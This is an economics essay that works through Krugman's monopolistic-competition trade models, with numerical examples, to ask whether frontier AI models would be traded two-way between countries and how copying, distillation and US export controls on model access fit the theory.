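# Does Krugman's increasing-returns model predict two-way trade in frontier AI models, and what follows for export controls on model access?

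## The question and the terms it uses

Krugman's increasing-returns model is a theory of why countries trade. The American economist Paul Krugman set it out in two papers, published in 1979 and 1980, showing how countries with similar workers, incomes and technology can gain by selling each other different versions of one kind of product. Frontier AI models, the most capable AI systems available at a given time, seem at first to be good candidates for such trade. They cost a lot to develop but little to supply to one more customer, and companies sell them across borders, mostly as paid access over the internet. Whether countries trade them this way matters for policy because a government can restrict foreign access with an export control, which is a legal limit on supplying goods, software or technology to foreign places or persons. The United States did this in June 2026.

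Economists have published a great deal on the theory and on trade in cars, textiles and machinery, but none appears to have tested Krugman's model on AI models. Applying it to them is therefore an inference that needs a separate argument.

### The puzzle of similar countries

In 2024 Canada sold finished vehicles and chassis worth C$49.9 billion to the United States and bought C$44.7 billion worth from it, according to *Canada in the North American Automotive Industry* (Mendoza, 2026). Both countries are rich and have long experience of making cars, and some of the same manufacturers operate in both. In his Nobel lecture, *The Increasing Returns Revolution in Trade and Geography*, Krugman (2008) used this trade as the prime example of what he called the "similar-similar problem": a huge part of world trade consists of similar countries exchanging similar products.

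The older theory of trade is of little help here. It rests on comparative advantage, the idea that countries trade because they differ. Suppose a worker in one country can produce either four tonnes of wheat or two bolts of cloth in a month, and a worker in another country can produce either one tonne or one bolt. The first country is more productive at both. But it gives up two tonnes of wheat for each bolt it makes, while the second gives up only one, so both can gain if the second makes cloth and buys wheat from the first. In the early nineteenth century, David Ricardo attributed such differences to technology. Eli Heckscher and Bertil Ohlin later attributed them to each country's stock of land, labour and capital.

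This fits Britain around 1910 very well. The country had plenty of capital and little land, and it exported manufactures and imported raw materials. By 1990, as Krugman pointed out, Britain both exported and imported mainly manufactures, and did far more of its trade with its European neighbours. *Trade and Geography* (2008), the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' background paper to Krugman's prize, calls it far-fetched to save the older theory by finding a special national talent behind every type of cloth or make of car.

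The alternative starts from costs. A firm pays a fixed cost once, however much it sells; designing a car is an example. Marginal cost is the cost of supplying one more unit, such as the steel, parts and labour in one more car. With a fixed cost F, a marginal cost c and x units of output, average cost is

AC = F/x + c,

which falls as x grows. Economists call this increasing returns. Take a car that costs $1 billion to design and $20,000 apiece to build. If the firm makes 50,000 of them, each costs $40,000 on average. If it makes 500,000, each costs $22,000.

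Drivers do not all want the same car. Each car model is a variety, a distinct version of the product that some buyers value for its difference from the rest. A country that made every variety for itself would make each in short, expensive runs. Two countries do better if they divide the varieties between them, make each in a long run, and trade. The economist Bela Balassa gave this explanation for European industry in 1966. Krugman and others turned it into a complete model, in which trade arises even between identical countries. The model does not determine which country makes which car.

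Much trade is one-way. Czarny, Folfas and Szarek-Piaskowska (2026), in *Intra-industry trade*, put the two-way share of world goods trade at about 32% in 2000 and 29% in 2022, and they cite earlier work that names the United States and China as a typical pair for one-way trade. Krugman argued similarly in the lecture that nobody could doubt that trade between the two countries reflected comparative advantage, since Chinese wages were then about 4% of the American level. This complicates the present question because the two countries also have the strongest developers of AI models.

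### Access, weights and computing power

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest capability available at a given time, so a model can lose that status when better ones appear. American examples include OpenAI's GPT models, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini.

An AI model is a large file of numbers, called weights, which the developer sets by training. Training is a fixed cost, while the chips and electricity needed to run the trained model for a customer are the marginal cost. When someone abroad uses the model, the export may be access to it, the weights themselves, or the computing power that runs them.

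With model access, the weights stay on the owner's servers. The customer types into an app or has their own software send requests through an API (application programming interface, which lets one program use another). Owners usually charge API customers by the token, a short piece of text. With open weights, the developer publishes the weights, and anyone may download and run them, usually for free. Computing power can cross a border as hardware, when a firm ships chips or servers, or as a service, when a customer rents time on machines abroad.

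A single use of a model can involve more than one of these. A company in São Paulo might download a Chinese developer's weights for free and run them on servers rented from an American cloud firm. Because the only payment goes to the American firm, trade statistics would show an American export of computing and no Chinese export. Export controls on one of these can also leave the others untouched. Cutting off access doesn't affect weights that foreigners have already downloaded, and banning chip shipments doesn't stop access over the internet.

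*Services Account*, a draft chapter of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) manual for recording international transactions, uses slightly different categories. It counts chatbots and cloud computing as computer services. It also counts a licence to use software as a computer service, but puts a licence to reproduce or distribute software under charges for intellectual property. By that rule, a foreign cloud company that pays a developer for the right to host and resell its model would probably be paying an intellectual-property charge, while the cloud company's customers would be buying a computer service. A free download involves no payment, so it adds nothing to recorded trade.

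### Why an API call is an export

A country exports a service whenever one of its residents supplies a service to a resident of another country. When a programmer in Toronto sends a question to a San Francisco company's model, the company's computers generate the answer and the programmer's employer pays for it. The United States has exported a computer service to Canada, just as it would export a consulting service if a consultant in San Francisco emailed a report to a client in Toronto.

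The way a company organises its sales can hide the export, though. The Inter-secretariat Working Group on National Accounts' *Compilation Guidance for Cloud Computing*, a consultation draft for statisticians, gives an example in which customers in country A pay 100 to a cloud company in country B, and A's accounts show an import of 100. If the company instead serves those customers through a subsidiary with a data centre in A, the customers and the subsidiary are both residents of A, so the accounts no longer show trade in services. The only cross-border flow they still show is the profit that the subsidiary sends home as dividends, which is 40 in the example.

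Multinationals may also sign the contract in one country and do the computing in another. Customers in A may pay 100 to a headquarters in country C for computing that a subsidiary carries out in B, and the headquarters may pass on 60 to cover the subsidiary's costs. Ideally, A's statisticians would record an import from B, where the work happens, but processing moves around, and often even the provider cannot easily tell where it took place. The Working Group therefore recommends following the payment in practice. For software that customers use online, the closest match to a model behind an API, it recommends naming the country of the firm that signed the contract. This can still mislead, because several billing centres in Luxembourg invoice for cloud services although the companies have neither headquarters nor cloud-related intellectual property there.

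Official figures are thus a poor guide to trade in models. American data on services are estimates, as the International Trade Administration's *Trade in Services Data* explains, whereas an electronic filing system closely tracks exports of goods. When the US Bureau of Economic Analysis asked multinationals special questions about cloud sales, few answered, and some of those that did had misunderstood the question. For China, Cheng and Zhang (2026) report a surplus of about $33 billion in digital services in *Nation's digital trade surplus doubles in 2025*, an article in the state-run *China Daily*, but the category ranges from telecoms to cloud computing and AI, so nobody could extract a figure for models from it.

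### Measuring two-way trade

Two-way trade, which economists call intra-industry trade, means that countries export and import products of the same industry. The usual measure is the Grubel–Lloyd index, which Herbert Grubel and Peter Lloyd proposed in 1975:

GL = 1 − |X − M| / (X + M).

In a given industry, X is a country's exports to a partner and M is its imports from that partner. If exports are 60 and imports 40, the gap is 20 and the total 100, so the index is 1 − 20/100 = 0.8. Equivalently, 40 of the exports match the 40 of imports, and this matched 80 is 0.8 of all trade. The index is 0 when trade runs in only one direction and 1 when exports equal imports. For Canadian–American trade in finished vehicles, the index is about 0.94 on Mendoza's figures for 2024.

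The measured share of two-way trade depends on how broadly an industry is defined. Canada has a surplus with the United States in finished vehicles and a deficit in parts. If vehicles, bodies and parts count as one industry, the surplus and the deficit largely cancel, giving an index of 0.97. The index drops to 0.90 when the three are calculated separately and weighted by their trade. The effect is much larger for the whole world. Brülhart (2009), in *An Account of Global Intra-industry Trade, 1962–2006*, found that 27% of goods trade in 2006 was two-way when he divided it into 1,161 industries, and 44% when he used 177.

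The same choice arises with AI. If the industry is "computer services", a country that buys American models and sells Americans programming work has two-way trade, even if it has never built a model. If the industry is frontier models alone, a country without a frontier developer has nothing to export and scores 0 with every country it buys from. The narrow definition is the relevant one here, but no official data exist for it.

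Brülhart calculates the index for pairs of countries because the phenomenon to be explained was simultaneous exports and imports between two particular partners. Pooling the partners can make one-way trade look two-way. For example, a country that bought all its models from the United States and sold its own only to Brazil would look like a two-way trader, although its trade with each of them ran one way.

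The index also does not measure how much countries trade, so it can be a misleading way to judge an export control. If a control cuts exports in the example from 60 to 40 and leaves imports at 40, total trade falls from 100 to 80, but the index rises from 0.8 to 1.

### Three questions about three kinds of trade

Whether countries sell frontier models to each other is a factual question, and the available statistics make it hard to answer. Whether Krugman's mechanism explains such trade is a separate question. Two-way trade could also arise because buyers use an expensive model from one country for hard tasks and a cheap one from another for easy tasks, in which case the trade would be in quality rather than variety. Increasing returns, the starting point of Krugman's model, might also be so strong that a single country develops all the frontier models, and then there would be no two-way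 trade in them.

A third question is what a limit on access would do, which depends largely on where else buyers can go. The car trade offers a loose comparison. The United States supplied 49.1% of Canada's light-vehicle imports by value in 2024 and 40% in 2026 up to late November, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Canadian auto sector moving away from U.S. imports amid trade war* (2026), which reports an analysis by the consultancy DesRosiers. Mexico, Japan, South Korea and Europe all gained share. A tariff only raises a product's price, while a ban on access removes the product, but in both cases the harm to the buyer depends on how good the next-best variety is.

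The answers may differ between pairs of countries. Trade among allies comes closest to the case Krugman had in mind. Czarny and colleagues put the index for all goods between Canada and the United States at 0.46 in both 2000 and 2022, well above the world average. Direct trade between the United States and China is harder to judge. Their trade in goods has mostly come from differences between the two economies, above all cheap labour. Cheap factory labour matters little for training a frontier model, so the pattern in goods may not carry over.

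The index for country pairs also does not capture competition in third countries. A Brazilian firm may choose between an American model and a Chinese one. Brazil's trade in models with each supplier could be entirely one-way, with an index of 0 in both cases, and an American limit on access would still send customers to the Chinese seller. CGTN (2026), a Chinese state broadcaster, reports that Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance are expanding in Asia, Europe, the Middle East and Latin America, and that ByteDance plans a large AI data centre in Brazil. If a Brazilian subsidiary sells model access from that centre to local customers, the sales will compete with American models but will not count as trade in services.

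## Krugman's model and its prediction of two-way trade

Krugman's 1979 and 1980 papers make the same basic argument, but the 1980 version is the better one to work through because its mathematics is simpler. *Scale Economies, Product Differentiation, and the Pattern of Trade*, the 1980 paper, takes its treatment of demand from a 1977 paper by Avinash Dixit and Joseph Stiglitz. It assumes monopolistic competition, in which many firms compete and each is the only seller of its own variety. Anyone may start a firm, so new firms enter until none makes a profit.

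### One country on its own

Everyone in the country has the same utility function, a formula for how well off a person is:

U = Σ cᵢ^θ, with 0 < θ < 1,

where cᵢ is the amount of variety i that the person consumes. Because θ is below 1, each extra unit of a variety adds less than the one before, so people prefer to spread their spending. With θ = 0.5, four units of one variety give a utility of 2, whereas one unit of each of four varieties gives 4. When θ is close to 1 the varieties are nearly interchangeable, and spreading gains a person very little.

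Labour is the only input. A firm that makes xᵢ units of its variety needs

lᵢ = α + βxᵢ

workers. Here α is the fixed cost and β the marginal cost, both counted in workers instead of dollars.

No two firms make the same variety, because there are far more possible varieties than the country has workers to make, all equally attractive to buyers, and a firm can switch to an unused one at no cost. Two firms making the same variety would have to share its buyers and undercut each other, when either could have a variety to itself for the same fixed cost.

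Buyers get the most from their income when the last dollar they spend on each variety adds the same amount of utility. In symbols, θcᵢ^(θ−1) = λpᵢ, where pᵢ is the price of variety i and λ is the extra utility from one more dollar of income. With many varieties on sale, no single firm's price has a noticeable effect on λ. Sales of each variety then depend on its own price in a simple way: a price rise of 1% cuts them by about σ%, where

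σ = 1/(1 − θ).

Economists call σ the elasticity of substitution because it also measures how readily buyers switch between varieties when relative prices change. If θ is 0.8, σ is 5.

A firm that faces this kind of demand earns the most by adding a fixed percentage to its marginal cost. If the wage is w, marginal cost is βw, and the best price is

p = βw/θ.

With θ = 0.8, the price is 25% above marginal cost. Each firm can ignore how its rivals will respond, because every firm is too small to affect the others noticeably. Markets with few firms are much harder to model because each firm has to consider its rivals' responses.

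The markup has to pay for the fixed cost. A firm's profit is px − (α + βx)w. If profits are positive, new firms enter with new varieties and draw buyers away from the existing ones, until sales per firm have fallen to the point where profit is zero. Solving for that point gives

x = αθ/[β(1 − θ)].

Let α be 2 and β be 1, with θ still 0.8. The firm earns a quarter of a wage on each unit above what the unit cost to make, and it has two wages of fixed cost to recover, so it breaks even at eight units. (Since β is in the denominator, the break-even output grows without limit as the cost of one more unit approaches zero.)

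It remains to count the firms. Each employs α + βx workers, which comes to α/(1 − θ), or 10 in the example. Everyone has a job, so a country with L workers has

n = L(1 − θ)/α

firms, and the same number of varieties. With 300 workers, that makes 30. A higher fixed cost means fewer varieties: doubling α to 4 would leave 15. So would a weaker taste for variety, with θ at 0.9 instead of 0.8. A larger population means more varieties but not larger firms, because L does not appear in the formula for x.

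### Opening trade

Suppose a second country has 100 workers and the same tastes and technology as the first. On its own, it makes 10 varieties. The two countries can ship goods to each other for free. Neither has a comparative advantage, so under the older theory they have no reason to trade.

They trade anyway, because nobody in either country can buy all 40 varieties without doing so. Wages and prices are the same in both countries, and each person spends equally on every variety. A quarter of the varieties come from the smaller country, so the 300 workers in the larger one spend a quarter of their 300 wages on imports, which is 75. The 100 workers in the smaller country spend three quarters of their income on imports, which is also 75. In general, imports in each direction, measured in wages, are

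LL*/(L + L*),

where L* is the number of workers in the second country.

| | Larger country | Smaller country |
|---|---|---|
| Workers | 300 | 100 |
| Varieties made, before and after trade | 30 | 10 |
| Varieties on sale before trade | 30 | 10 |
| Varieties on sale after trade | 40 | 40 |
| Imports, in wages | 75 | 75 |
| Share of income spent on imports | 25% | 75% |

The whole gain from trade comes from wider choice, since no one consumes a larger quantity than before. Each worker in the larger country used to buy 0.8 units spread over 30 varieties, and now buys 0.8 units spread over 40. For the larger country, the wider choice is worth as much as consuming about 7% more of everything. For the smaller one, it is worth about 41% more, because its people had far fewer varieties to choose from before trade.

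The volume of trade depends on how the 400 workers are divided and is greatest when the two countries are the same size. Two countries of 200 workers would each import 100, half of their income, while a country of 390 and a country of 10 would each import slightly less than 10.

The model does not determine which country makes which varieties. If a firm in each country swapped varieties with the other, prices, wages, trade volumes and everyone's welfare would stay the same. Krugman was not troubled by this indeterminacy because all the varieties are equally good, though he added that it might matter in less special models. In his Nobel lecture, he recalled that theorists at the time "invoked some notion of randomness" to explain who made what, without a particular random process in mind. They had moved from asking which goods a country exports to asking how much it trades and how much it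 gains.

That change makes Krugman's model awkward to apply to export controls. A government that restricts foreign access to a particular AI model presumably thinks it matters who has that AI model. In Krugman's model it would not matter, because any other variety would do as well.

The one-industry version is also a weak test of whether trade is two-way. With only one industry and balanced trade, a country's exports equal its imports in that industry, so the Grubel–Lloyd index must be 1. We need a model with at least two industries to find out when trade within industries exceeds trade between them.

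### Larger firms in the 1979 version

Although the 1980 model starts from economies of scale, trade in it does not change the size of firms or make any product cheaper. Krugman called the lack of effect on firm size "an unsatisfactory result", but accepted it because a constant σ made the rest of the mathematics manageable.

His 1979 paper, *Increasing Returns, Monopolistic Competition, and International Trade*, does not have this problem, because buyers in its model become more sensitive to price as the number of varieties grows. Krugman thought this was probably the normal case, since products in a more crowded range are likely to be closer substitutes. (His paper on technology transfer from the same year is a separate work.)

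For example, suppose two countries have 210 workers each and the same costs as before, the demand curve for each variety is a straight line, and buyers' sensitivity to price is 5 before trade. Each country starts with 21 firms making eight units apiece. When trade opens, people spread their spending over more varieties and buy less of each. On a straight-line demand curve, buyers are more sensitive to price at smaller quantities, so their sensitivity rises, in this case to 7. Firms have to cut their markup from 25% to about 17%. Each firm then needs to sell 12 units to recover its fixed cost, and it employs 14 workers instead of 10. The 420 workers in the two countries can therefore staff only 30 firms, down from 42.

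Everyone gains because prices fall by about 7% and they can choose from 30 varieties instead of 21, though the world as a whole makes 12 fewer varieties. *What is New Trade Theory?*, a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution from the week of Krugman's prize, illustrates the same result with letters. Before trade, one country makes A, B and C and the other makes X, Y and Z. After trade opens, the world makes only A, B, X and Y.

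If frontier models behaved like the products in Krugman's 1979 model, trade would leave the world with fewer developers than if every country built its own, and each developer would spread its training costs over more customers. The 1980 version has no such effect, but both versions predict two-way trade between identical countries.

### Transport costs and the home market effect

Krugman then added transport costs by assuming that only a fraction g of each shipment arrives. Foreign buyers therefore pay p/g for each unit they receive. They respond to price just as domestic buyers do, so firms have no reason to change their markup, and the number and size of firms also stay the same. The only change is in wages, which are higher in the larger country. At equal wages, every firm would prefer to be near the larger market, so wages in the smaller country must be lower to keep its workers employed.

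With a second industry, transport costs also affect what each country exports. In his Nobel lecture, Krugman explained why with the example of a firm that sells beer in two countries and can build one brewery or two. Suppose it sells 5 million bottles a year in one country and 1 million in the other, and shipping costs 10 cents a bottle. A second brewery would save $100,000 a year in shipping. If it costs more than that to run, the firm will build only one brewery, in the larger market, and export to the smaller.

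The full version has two industries, which Krugman called alpha and beta, and two countries that are mirror images of each other. Each has 100 workers, say. In the home country 60 of them buy only alpha products and 40 buy only beta products, and in the foreign country it is the other way round. The symmetry keeps wages equal. Let r be the demand for an imported variety, counting what melts on the way, relative to the demand for a domestic one. Then

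r = g^(θ/(1−θ)).

Each firm must sell enough to break even wherever it is, and this fixes the ratio of alpha varieties made at home, n, to those made abroad, n*:

n/n* = (L/L* − r)/(1 − rL/L*),

where L and L* are now the numbers of alpha buyers in the two countries.

Suppose θ is 0.8 and about 16% of each shipment melts, which makes r equal to 0.5. The home country has 60% of the alpha buyers, or 1.5 times as many as the foreign country. The formula gives it four times as many alpha varieties, or 80% of the total. It exports alpha products worth about 26.7 wages and imports alpha products worth about 6.7. With increasing returns and transport costs, a country tends to be a net exporter of the products for which it has a large domestic market, which is called the home market effect.

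Trade in alpha is still two-way in this example, but the Grubel–Lloyd index is down to 0.4. If the home country had twice as many alpha buyers as the foreign country, n* would fall to zero and trade in alpha would be one-way. Trade within an industry is two-way only when L/L* lies between r and 1/r.

Cheaper transport narrows that range. Sending text to a model abroad costs almost nothing, so g would presumably be close to 1 for model access. If g were 0.99, r would be about 0.96, and a country with only 51% of the buyers would end up with the entire industry. If g were exactly 1, a firm's location would no longer matter, and the location of production would again be indeterminate. But buyers may distrust a foreign supplier, or the product may work less well in their language, and either would act much like a transport cost. It is hard to say in advance whether such frictions are large enough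 to keep trade in models two-way.

Stronger economies of scale also narrow the range. In equilibrium, the exponent θ/(1 − θ) equals the ratio of a firm's variable costs to its fixed cost, which is 4 in the example (eight workers make units and two cover the fixed cost). When fixed costs are a larger share of total costs, the exponent is smaller, r is closer to 1, and an industry concentrates more easily in one country. Two-way trade in this theory therefore requires increasing returns, but stronger increasing returns do not always favor it.

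Krugman also looked at a large and a small country whose people want the same mix of products. If one industry has increasing returns and the other has constant returns and free transport, wages are equal in the two countries, and the larger country is a net exporter of the goods with increasing returns. He mentioned that people had explained American aircraft exports this way. By the same reasoning, the United States would be a net exporter of frontier models just because it has so many customers for them.

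This last result depends on the assumption that the other industry's goods can be shipped for free. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences notes that farm products in reality cost at least as much to ship as manufactures. The economist Donald Davis showed in 1998 that such costs could cancel the home market effect. Krugman and two co-authors replied a year later that a similar mechanism returns if farm products also come in different varieties.

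The Academy described the evidence on the effect as mixed in 2008. Costinot, Donaldson and colleagues later ran a cleaner test on medicines in *The More We Die, The More We Sell?* (2016). They used the make-up of each country's population to predict which diseases its people would die from, and hence which drugs they would want. Using predicted demand avoids the problem that people may buy a lot of a product because their country is good at making it. Higher predicted demand at home was associated with higher exports, and more strongly than with imports, so countries tended to be net exporters of the drugs they needed most. Drugs have a similar cost structure to AI models, but patents protect drugs from copying for years.

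The Swedish economist Staffan Burenstam Linder argued in 1961 that countries export what they have a home market for. Krugman recalled in the lecture that he began the work meaning to refute this, but he changed his mind after working through the algebra.

### When two-way trade dominates

The third paper, *Intraindustry Specialization and the Gains from Trade* (Krugman 1981), brings back comparative advantage. Each country has two industries and two kinds of worker, with each kind able to work only in its own industry. The home country has 2 − z workers of the first kind and z of the second, in arbitrary units, and the foreign country has the reverse. The countries are identical if z is 1, and if z is near 0, each has almost nobody who can work in one of the industries. Everyone spends half their income on each industry's products, and transport is free.

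When z = 0.4, the home country has 80% of the world's workers in industry 1, so it makes 80% of the varieties in that industry and 20% of the varieties in industry 2. Foreigners, whose total income equals the home country's, spend half of it on industry 1, and 80% of that half goes to the home country. Home exports are therefore worth 40% of national income in industry 1 and, by the same steps, 10% in industry 2. Imports are worth 10% of national income in industry 1 and 40% in industry 2. The gaps between exports and imports in the two industries add up to 60% of income, and exports plus imports add up to 100%, so the Grubel–Lloyd index for the two industries together is 1 − 60/100 = 0.4.

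That is the value of z, and the match holds for every z:

GL = z.

The two-way share of trade equals z, the similarity of the countries. Exports are half of national income whatever z is, so similar countries trade as much as dissimilar ones, but more of their trade is two-way.

The strength of scale economies does not appear in this formula. Some fixed cost is essential, because without one each country would make every variety for itself, but a larger fixed cost does not raise the two-way share. The strength of scale economies does affect who gains from trade. Trade gives everyone more varieties, but it lowers the relative wage of workers who were scarce in their own country and now compete with plentiful ones abroad. If θ is below 0.5, varieties are very different from one another and scale economies are strong, so the extra variety outweighs the loss and everyone gains. If θ is 0.8, scarce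 workers gain only if z is above about 0.82.

Krugman built this version to explain Balassa's observation that freer trade within the European Common Market had not wiped out any member's manufacturing industries, despite widespread fears that it would. The members were similar, and they specialised within industries instead of giving them up. Trade with poorer countries works differently, and it was growing. According to the lecture, average hourly pay for workers in America's main trading partners was 76% of the American level in 1975, 81% in 1990 and 65% in 2005. Krugman concluded that comparative advantage was regaining importance.

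For frontier models, two-way trade would depend on how similar countries are in their supplies of inputs such as researchers, chips and electricity, relative to the rest of their economies. Even a rich country with few of these inputs would mostly import its models and pay for them with other exports.

The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences summarises economists' tests of the combined theory on ordinary goods. Early work by Elhanan Helpman in 1987 supported it. David Hummels and James Levinsohn then found that it also fitted trade among poorer countries, where differentiated products could hardly matter much. They concluded that some other force must explain much of world trade. Later studies were more favourable to the theory, and one of them, by Werner Antweiler and Daniel Trefler in 2002, found increasing returns in about a third of industries. But the problem that Hummels and Levinsohn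 raised applies to AI models too. Even good data showing that countries sell each other models in the predicted amounts would not establish that they do so for Krugman's reasons.

### What the prediction needs

Krugman himself acknowledged that his assumptions were unrealistic. He called them "extremely restrictive" in the 1980 paper, and in the lecture he went further, saying he saw no good reason to think that the Dixit–Stiglitz assumptions were "remotely true in reality". He had chosen them to get a workable example of something the older theory left out, and one of his rules for research was "Dare to be silly". Many economists disliked this approach at first. Some discussants of the early papers thought the exercise pointless, and others insisted that goods that all entered utility in the same way must be perfect substitutes.

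An unrealistic assumption does no harm if the result would survive without it. Krugman argued that trade between similar countries appears in almost any model with economies of scale, and that the link between similarity and two-way trade holds in much more general ones. The exact formulas are more fragile. In applying the theory to frontier models, five of the assumptions need checking:

- There are many firms, each too small for its price to affect the others. A handful of large developers would watch each other's prices and releases, and the simple markup rule would no longer follow.

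- The varieties are symmetric. This is less strict than it sounds, since an appendix to the 1981 paper shows that one product may be worth twice as much per unit as another, provided that it also costs twice as much per unit to make and has the same fixed cost. A model that is better than its rivals and no dearer to run would break the symmetry.

- Entry is free. Anyone can pay the fixed cost α and start selling a new variety, in either country. If only a few companies can raise the money or obtain the chips, profits may persist, and a country's number of varieties will no longer follow from its size.

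- Sales can recover the fixed cost. For this a firm has to remain the only seller of its variety, at a price above marginal cost. If a rival could copy the variety cheaply, competition would push the price towards βw and leave nothing to pay for α.

- Buyers want variety. In the formula, each person buys a little of everything, which is a strange description of a company that uses one model for all its work. But the economist Kelvin Lancaster showed at about the same time that two-way trade also arises if each buyer has a single favourite, as long as the favourites differ. It would not arise if everyone had the same favourite and could buy it at the same price.

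## What near-free copying does to the model

Software costs almost nothing to reproduce, but whether Krugman's prediction of two-way trade holds for AI models depends on who can reproduce them. The prediction still holds if the developer can supply each additional customer at very little cost. It fails if rivals can freely copy an AI model they didn't pay to develop, because then nobody can recover the fixed cost.

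### Cheap supply by the developer

Krugman's 1980 paper does not discuss very low marginal costs, but its formulas cover them. The price is βw/θ and the break-even output is αθ/[β(1 − θ)]. Multiplying the two gives a firm's revenue, and β cancels:

px = αw/(1 − θ).

Revenue per firm therefore depends on the fixed cost and on buyers' taste for variety, but not on marginal cost. The number of varieties, L(1 − θ)/α, and the value of trade, LL*/(L + L*), do not depend on marginal cost either. The table shows the results of lowering marginal cost in the earlier example of countries with 300 and 100 workers, with α at 2 and θ at 0.8.

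| Marginal cost β | Price, in wages | Units sold per firm | Revenue per firm, in wages | Varieties on sale | Imports in each direction, in wages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.25 | 8 | 10 | 40 | 75 |
| 0.1 | 0.125 | 80 | 10 | 40 | 75 |
| 0.001 | 0.00125 | 8,000 | 10 | 40 | 75 |

People are far better off in the bottom row, where a wage buys a thousand times as much as in the top row, but they spend the same share of their income on imports. The share is the same because all firms cut their prices together, which gives buyers no reason to switch between them. If only one firm halved its price, its sales would rise about 32-fold and its revenue 16-fold, at the expense of the other firms.

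At exactly β = 0, the 1980 model breaks down because no finite output maximizes profit. Its demand formula makes revenue proportional to x^θ, which keeps rising with output. A firm normally stops expanding when the extra revenue no longer covers the cost of the extra units, but if those units cost nothing to produce, it never reaches that point.

This is a peculiarity of the demand formula. With a straight-line demand curve, revenue has a maximum. For example, a firm that can sell 100 − p units at a price of p, and makes them at no cost, earns the most at a price of 50.

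The 1979 version can therefore handle a marginal cost of zero, but trade then does not reduce the number of firms. In the earlier example with straight-line demand, each country had 210 workers and trade reduced the number of firms from 42 to 30. If β is zero, each firm needs only the two workers who make up its fixed cost, so each country has 105 firms with or without trade. When trade opens, each firm sells 48 units instead of 24 and charges half as much. Firms closed in the original example only because the survivors needed more workers to make more units. If supplying a model takes few resources compared with developing it, Krugman's 1979 version gives less reason to expect that trade will reduce the number of developers.

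Frontier models are not at this limit, since running one for customers takes chips and electricity. Companies' accounts give some idea of the cost. Even a cost close to zero would not refute the prediction of two-way trade.

### Copying by others

Economists call a good rival if one person's use of it prevents another's, as with a sandwich, and excludable if its owner can keep others from using it. Romer (1990), in *Endogenous Technological Change*, pointed out that a computer program is nonrival, but that copyright law or copy protection can make it excludable. An AI model's weights are also nonrival, because any number of data centres can run the same file. Time on the chips that run it is rival, and a customer who buys model access pays for both the weights and the chip time.

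Romer's main example was a disk drive. A firm spends 10,000 hours of engineers' time on a design, builds a $10 million factory and hires 100 workers, and makes 100,000 drives a year. To make 200,000, it needs a second factory and another 100 workers, but it can use the same design. In symbols,

F(A, kX) = kF(A, X),

where F is output, A is the design, X stands for the factory and its workers, and k is 2 in this case. If competition pushed the price of a drive down to marginal cost, revenue would just cover the workers' wages and the interest on the factory. Nothing would be left for the engineers.

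Romer concluded that a theory of privately funded research has to give firms some market power. He used the same kind of monopolistic competition as Krugman, with a permanent patent on each design. *Trade, Growth, and Product Innovation* (Góes, 2023) models trade among many countries in which firms everywhere can buy a new variety as soon as someone invents it, but each inventor keeps perpetual rights over its variety. Theories of this kind can therefore accommodate nonrival goods as long as someone can exclude copiers.

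Quah (2003), in *Digital Goods and the New Economy*, considered a market in which early buyers of a digital good may copy and resell it. They compete with its creator, and the price falls to the cost of making a copy. Quah argued that, without intellectual property rights, this is ordinary competition, not theft or piracy. It is efficient once the good exists, because everyone who values it can have it. But a creator who expects the price to be too low to pay for development has no commercial reason to make the first copy, even if the price is above zero.

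In Krugman's model, an imitator pays the same fixed cost α as an inventor, so it does better to choose an unused variety and have that market to itself. Suppose a rival could make one of the 40 varieties without paying α. Before the rival enters, the original firm sells eight units at 1.25 wages each, which just recovers the two wages it spent on development. Each unit costs one wage to make (β = 1), so the rival can undercut any price above 1 and still make money, and the two firms cut prices until both charge 1. The original firm then never recovers its two wages, and it would not have entered if it had foreseen this.

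Even a small cost of copying might keep a rival out, because a rival that spent half a wage to copy the product would lose that money in the same price war. Copying is more attractive if the rival's version differs somewhat from the original, or if the original is not on sale in the rival's market.

Distillation, or training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, produces something between a copy and a new product. Romer acknowledged that the line between the two is always unclear. In his model, the owner of a patented widget can stop others from making widgets but not from studying one to design a "wodget", so he called designs partially excludable. He also assumed that new goods are never close substitutes for old ones, which he admitted was unrealistic because it means that nothing becomes obsolete.

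Suppose a distilled model is a wodget, a new variety that buyers like as much as any other. Distillation then lowers followers' fixed cost. If that cost is one wage instead of two, free entry will continue until each firm sells only four units, and firms that paid two wages will recover only one. Distillation could thus ruin the developers it depends on even if no one made an exact copy. The developers would avoid this if buyers paid extra for their models' higher quality, but Krugman's model doesn't include differences in quality.

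### Trade in goods and flows of ideas

Free copying would also replace trade. In the example, each country imports varieties worth 75 wages. If local firms could make the foreign varieties without paying α, buyers could get the same 40 varieties at home for 1 wage per unit instead of 1.25, and imports would stop. People would be better off until they wanted new varieties, because no firm would have a reason to develop them.

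Romer made this point more generally in a later paper, *Which Parts of Globalization Matter for Catch-up Growth?* Trade in goods is an imperfect substitute for flows of the underlying ideas, so freer flows of ideas should go with less conventional trade. If countries someday buy fewer AI models from each other, they may have learned to make their own.

Luis Rivera-Batiz and Romer had compared the two kinds of exchange in *Economic Integration and Endogenous Growth* (1991). They considered two identical countries whose researchers are more productive when they have more existing designs to learn from. Each year, researchers add

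δH_A A

new designs, where A is the number of designs they can study, H_A is the amount of skilled labour in research and δ is its productivity. If the countries trade goods but their researchers see only domestic designs, long-run growth does not change. Inventors can sell to twice as many buyers, but factories now use twice as many kinds of machine and can pay skilled workers twice as much, so no more of them go into research. If researchers can study foreign designs too, A doubles and growth more than doubles, because some skilled workers also move into research.

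These results depend on which inputs research uses. When Rivera-Batiz and Romer assumed instead that research uses the same inputs as manufacturing, trade in goods was enough to raise growth, and sharing ideas did not raise it further.

In both versions, inventors keep the exclusive right to sell what they have designed. The argument for flows of ideas therefore supports letting foreigners learn from a design, as with the wodget, but not copying that leaves the inventor unpaid. Learning and copying are hard to separate with AI models, because a distiller learns from a model by using it and may then sell a close substitute.

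### How long a developer needs before a copy arrives

Copies of a new product usually take some time to appear, and Quah noted that slow or costly copying can keep prices above zero even in a competitive market. How much time a developer needs depends on its fixed cost, its monthly sales and its margin, which is the share of sales left after the cost of supplying them. If a copy immediately destroys the margin,

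required monthly sales = fixed cost / (margin × months before the copy).

If a hypothetical model cost $1 billion to develop and has a margin of 50%, the developer has to sell $2 billion of access to break even (αw/(1 − θ) in Krugman's notation, with θ at 0.5). To reach that before a copy arrives, it needs sales of $667 million a month if the copy takes three months, or $333 million a month if it takes six.

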